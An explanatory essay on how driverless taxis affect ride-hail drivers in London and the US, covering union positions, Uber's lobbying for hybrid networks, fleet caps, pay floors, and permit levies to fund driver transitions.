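In August 2026, TfL approved a one-year trial of up to 15 vehicles from Uber and the British company Wayve, according to the London Assembly's *Transport Committee responds to TfL approval of supervised robocab service in London* (2026). A licensed driver sits at the wheel, so the trial doesn't yet remove anybody's job.

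London has about 120,000 private-hire drivers, according to Mayor Sadiq Khan in remarks reported by TaxiPoint. Their unions disagree about what to ask for. In June, GMB's conference called for a levy on robotaxi operators to pay for a transition fund, according to the Morning Star's *More than 300,000 jobs at risk from robotaxis launching this summer* (2026). GMB also wants TfL and the government to start planning retraining and redeployment before driverless services begin. IWGB, a smaller union that organises many gig workers, wants no robotaxis at all. Its petition, *Sadiq Khan, Say NO to driverless cars*, asks the mayor and TfL to refuse consent.

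GMB's position gives TfL something to negotiate over with an operator. IWGB's position could strengthen GMB's, because an operator has more reason to pay drivers if TfL might really refuse consent. But nobody has tested whether TfL could lawfully make its consent depend on those payments.

The London Assembly, which scrutinises the mayor, supports much of what GMB wants. In its October report, *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the assembly's Transport Committee asks TfL to seek a fair transition and funding for private-hire drivers. The committee also recommends that TfL receive powers to issue and withdraw permits and to limit fleets under rules planned for 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026), but the assembly can't make the government agree.

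Ministers emphasise new jobs instead. The transport secretary, Heidi Alexander, has claimed that driverless cars will create 38,000 jobs by the middle of the next decade. Wolmar (2026) disputes this figure in *London is the big test for driverless cars*. Even if she is right, 38,000 is far fewer than Britain's roughly 300,000 private-hire drivers, and many of the new jobs may need engineering or software skills.

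### Why Uber sided with a union

Uber spent years fighting drivers' organisations, but in 2026 it joined some of them in asking American lawmakers to slow down robotaxis. Uber wants any company that offers driverless rides to run a "hybrid network" that also uses human drivers, according to *Uber tries to slow driverless cars by siding with union* (Sellers, 2026), which summarises the Financial Times' reporting. In New Jersey, its lobbyists proposed that humans drive at least 85 per cent of each operator's rides during a three-year pilot.

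The rule would affect Waymo much more than Uber. Robotaxis provide less than 0.5 per cent of Uber's trips worldwide. If the share in New Jersey were similar, Uber could increase its driverless rides thirtyfold before reaching the 15 per cent limit. Waymo would need nearly six human-driven rides for every driverless one, and it has no network of drivers to provide them. It would have to build one, join a rival's app or stay out of the state.

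Uber wants to remain the company through which people book rides. It sold its self-driving unit in 2020 and has since committed more than $10 billion to vehicles and stakes in other companies' technology, so it doesn't oppose robotaxis as such. The union, 32BJ SEIU, represents service workers in New York and elsewhere and wants to preserve work for people. Its president, Manny Pastreich, told the Financial Times that the joint pressure had helped delay robotaxis, but that he wasn't counting on Uber's support to last.

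He has good reason for caution. A former Uber executive told the newspaper, "For AVs to scale, drivers have to lose." Once Uber's partners can supply enough driverless cars, Uber will benefit from a looser limit and the union from a tighter one. The 85 per cent rule guarantees drivers a share of rides rather than an income, so they could keep that share and still earn less if Uber raised its fee. The union would get more from the alliance by asking Uber for a lasting commitment on pay while the company still needs its help.

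Waymo replies that such rules are unnecessary because its cars already operate alongside human-driven services in several cities. The two do coexist in the market as a whole, but this doesn't address drivers' concern about how fast their part of it will shrink.

### Fleet limits and pay floors

A fleet limit directly controls how quickly drivers lose trips. On the earlier figures for February 2026, each Waymo car provided about 6,900 rides a year. A full-time driver working 250 days a year at 15 trips a day provides 3,750. Each robotaxi provides as many rides as nearly two drivers, and 200 robotaxis provide as many as about 370 drivers. But the Washington bill's limit applies to each operator separately, so five operators could run 1,000 cars in total.

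The study of Uber's arrival only partly supports such limits. The cities where taxi drivers lost least had restricted the number of taxis, not the number of Uber cars. Their drivers may have done better because fewer taxis were competing for the remaining passengers. If so, there is a case for limiting the number of human drivers too. In 2025 the London Assembly asked the government for the power to limit the number of private-hire vehicles.

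Economists disagree on whether limiting driver numbers helps drivers. *Regulating TNCs* (2019), a mathematical model of ride-hailing, predicts that a limit harms them because it lets the platform hire cheaper drivers. It predicts that a minimum wage would raise both pay and employment at the platform's expense. The Seattle study suggests that a pay floor alone may not work, since new drivers can absorb the gain. New York City has combined the two policies since 2019, with a pay floor for app drivers and a limit on new licences. Its floor accounts for drivers' waiting time, so it can rise if robotaxis leave them idle. However, a higher floor would also make human-driven rides more expensive and give passengers another reason to choose a robotaxi.

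### Permits that pay for the transition

A fee can raise money for drivers as well as slow automation. The best-known proposal for such a fee is in *Managing the Transition to Driverless Road Freight Transport*, which the International Transport Forum published in 2017 with truck manufacturers, the road transport employers' association IRU and the International Transport Workers' Federation. It estimated that up to 4.4 million of 6.4 million driving jobs in Europe and the United States could become unnecessary by 2030 if companies adopted driverless trucks quickly. Companies have not done so, and the estimate now looks far too high for 2030.

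The report recommended a temporary permit system in which a government would limit how many driverless trucks could operate, charge their operators for permits and use the money to support drivers who lost work. An advisory board of unions, haulage companies, manufacturers and government would help guide the transition. The government could end the system as adoption spread and drivers moved on.

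No government seems to have adopted the full scheme for trucks or taxis. Many cities and states license automated vehicles, but safety licences raise no money for drivers. The closest precedents date from Uber's arrival. In 2016, Massachusetts charged ride-hail companies 20 cents a trip and set aside five cents of it to help the taxi industry adapt. In 2018, the Australian state of Victoria introduced a one-dollar levy on each taxi and ride-hail trip, after abolishing its system of valuable taxi licences. It paid licence holders A$100,000 for their first licence and A$50,000 for each of up to three more.

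The main weakness of licence buyouts such as Victoria's is that they pay whoever owns the licence. A driver who rented a taxi from an investor could lose the work while the investor received the payment. Private-hire drivers in London and most American ride-hail drivers have no licence they can sell, so a buyout would give them nothing. Help with car loans would reach more of them, but it would also reward those who had borrowed most.

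Income support matches drivers' losses more closely. Suppose a fund paid each displaced driver $9,000 a year, a quarter of a $36,000 income, assuming the driver found other work at lower pay. Because each robotaxi does the work of nearly two drivers, its operator would owe about $16,600 a year for each vehicle, or $2.40 a ride. If only half of robotaxi rides replaced taxi trips, $1.20 a ride would be enough. The fund would grow with the fleet, but it would need a loan or an advance payment to help the first drivers affected.

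Deciding who qualifies is harder, because many people drive for a few hours a week and start or stop without telling anybody. Platform and tax records from before robotaxis arrived could show who had depended on driving, which is another reason to collect the earnings data that Singapore's union leaders want. Singapore's support for private-hire drivers pays for training and hiring but does not replace lost income.

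### Passengers' gains and the cost of delay

If robotaxis are safer, passengers have the strongest claim to faster deployment. *Waymo Comes to San Diego* (2026) puts Waymo's rate of serious crashes about 90 per cent below that of human drivers. If that holds elsewhere, each year of delay will lead to injuries that robotaxis would have prevented, including injuries to pedestrians who never take taxis. The London Assembly's committee doubts that results from American cities will apply in London. The most useful comparison for this debate would be between robotaxis and taxi and ride-hail drivers, rather than all motorists.

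The promised lower fares have mostly not arrived yet. The San Diego report puts Waymo's prices 10 to 27 per cent above those of Uber and Lyft, and figures from The Rideshare Guy show slightly longer average waits for a Waymo. Many passengers choose it anyway, presumably because they value the privacy or the smoother ride.

Robotaxis can help blind passengers whom drivers refuse because of their guide dogs. But the vehicles on trial in London can't carry wheelchairs, and there would be no driver to help an older passenger to the door. The Washington bill includes a deadline for wheelchair access, which would be much easier to enforce before operators buy large fleets.

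Introducing robotaxis too quickly could also harm passengers. A working paper by Francisco Castro, Jian Gao and Sébastien Martin, described by UCLA Anderson Review, suggests that a badly managed mix of robotaxis and human drivers can worsen service and reduce drivers' income. If drivers quit because robotaxis take the steady daytime trips, too few may remain to meet demand on a Saturday night.

Projections by S&P Global, cited by Gridwise, suggest that robotaxis will need to charge about $1 a mile to be profitable on a large scale, compared with $3.25 for a human-driven ride. Passengers would then save $11.25 on a five-mile trip, and the levy of $2.40 would take about a fifth of that. They could compensate the drivers who lost these trips and still be much better off than if the city had delayed robotaxis or kept them out. At today's fares, robotaxis don't save passengers money, so the levy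 would have to come from Waymo's investors or from passengers who already pay extra.
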